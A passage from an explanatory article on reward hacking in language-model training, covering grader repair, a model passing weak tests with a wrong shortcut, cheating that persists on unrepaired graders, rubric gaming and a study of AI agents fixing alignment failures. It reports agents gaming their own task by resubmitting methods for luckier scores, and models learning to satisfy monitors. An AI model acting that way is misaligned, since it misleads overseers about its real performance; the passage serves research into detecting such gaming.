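Removing tasks failed because false alarms accumulated, leaving only 5 of the 256 tasks by step 55. Giving zero reward stopped the cheating but also punished honest programs that were too slow for the clean rerun. The researchers seem to have trained each version only once, so some of the gap between 40.0% and 46.7% may be due to chance.

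The repair system also had false alarms. The 29,709 correct solutions in two training runs triggered 448 needless repair jobs, and the system rejected every resulting patch. A patch that blocks a correct solution should usually block the reference solution too. This assumes that all correct solutions get the same test results, which the `get_annotation` example shows isn't always true. By comparison, a model that looked only at the code wrongly flagged 5.6% of correct solutions. When its verdicts determined the reward, it penalised about 86 correct solutions for every real cheat. Models can also learn to satisfy a monitor without behaving any better.

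Some wrong solutions pass without altering the tests. One number puzzle had only two test inputs, 3 and 7, and the answer to both was 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. To catch such cases, the system generates new inputs and checks whether the model's passing solutions agree on them. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the reference solution supplies the right answer for a new test. On 32 tasks with very few tests, this reduced cheating from 22.3% to 2.1%. The check fails when every solution makes the same mistake, a weakness it shares with majority voting, so the system then has to compare the shared answer with the task description.

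Retraining on repaired graders doesn't necessarily undo what a model has learned. When Lu and colleagues began repairing the graders for a model that already cheated, cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. After 80 steps, though, the model still cheated in 85.7% of attempts on new tasks with unrepaired graders. A model trained with repairs from the start didn't cheat on those tasks at all.

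Nobody had to approve individual patches in this experiment, but the researchers wrote the detectors and so decided in advance what counted as suspicious. The reference solutions mattered less, since a version that replaced them with earlier honest solutions solved 45.8% of the new tasks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may still need to review tasks with unclear descriptions.

### Rubrics that change as the model learns

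Developers can't test essays or medical advice by running code, so they often grade them with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a model judge applies. Recent work looks for gaming in both the judge and the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks the judge by having a stronger model from a different family regrade the answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise further and further above the stronger model's, the model being trained has probably learned to exploit that judge.

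The rubric may also be incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its original version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. The rubric rewarded thorough coverage more than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance, so a better judge using the same rubric would not have fixed the problem.

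Developers can look for such gaps before training, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), or revise the rubric as gaps appear. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that keeps adding rules against the gaming it detects during training. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its changes on a longer history of problems and revisions. One model examines individual answers for gaming and for flaws in the rubric. Another summarises the findings, looks up similar cases in that history, and then adds, removes or reweights criteria. It can also raise the standard once the trained model easily meets the existing criteria.

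Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on outside benchmarks. It scored 41.6% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 38.8% for the best competing method, and 36.0 compared with 33.0 on a medical benchmark. These gains suggest the revisions helped overall, but they don't show how often the reviser mistook a good answer for gaming. The reported margins of error come from testing the same trained model five times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

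This loop receives more than training feedback. The examining model receives the overall aim of training and may also receive correct answers. Both it and the reviser are much larger than the model in training. For question-specific rubrics, the loop also starts from criteria supplied with the dataset.

### Correcting a fault that someone has named

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could correct a model's behaviour after people had chosen which fault to fix and how to measure it. The report was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title describes its scope better.

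The researchers chose ten failures and three to five benchmarks for each. The failures were deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal), obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the results.

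For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has made half the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The system also disqualified any method that clearly reduced performance on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

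For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced most of the failures in simulated conversations. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise, so the result depended on the researchers' choice of measures.

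The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. This comparison strongly favoured the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues don't consider it a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human guidance, they gave some agents a person's idea as a starting point, and those agents did about as well as agents that chose their own.

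The agents sometimes gamed their own task. A model monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method, but the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cheating.

It is also unclear how long the corrections last, because the researchers didn't test whether they survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, according to Anthropic, where part of the team works. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would then have nothing to optimise. For example, the fixation on goblins that Rogero describes falls outside all ten categories, so somebody would have had to notice it and write a test for it before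 the agents could start work.
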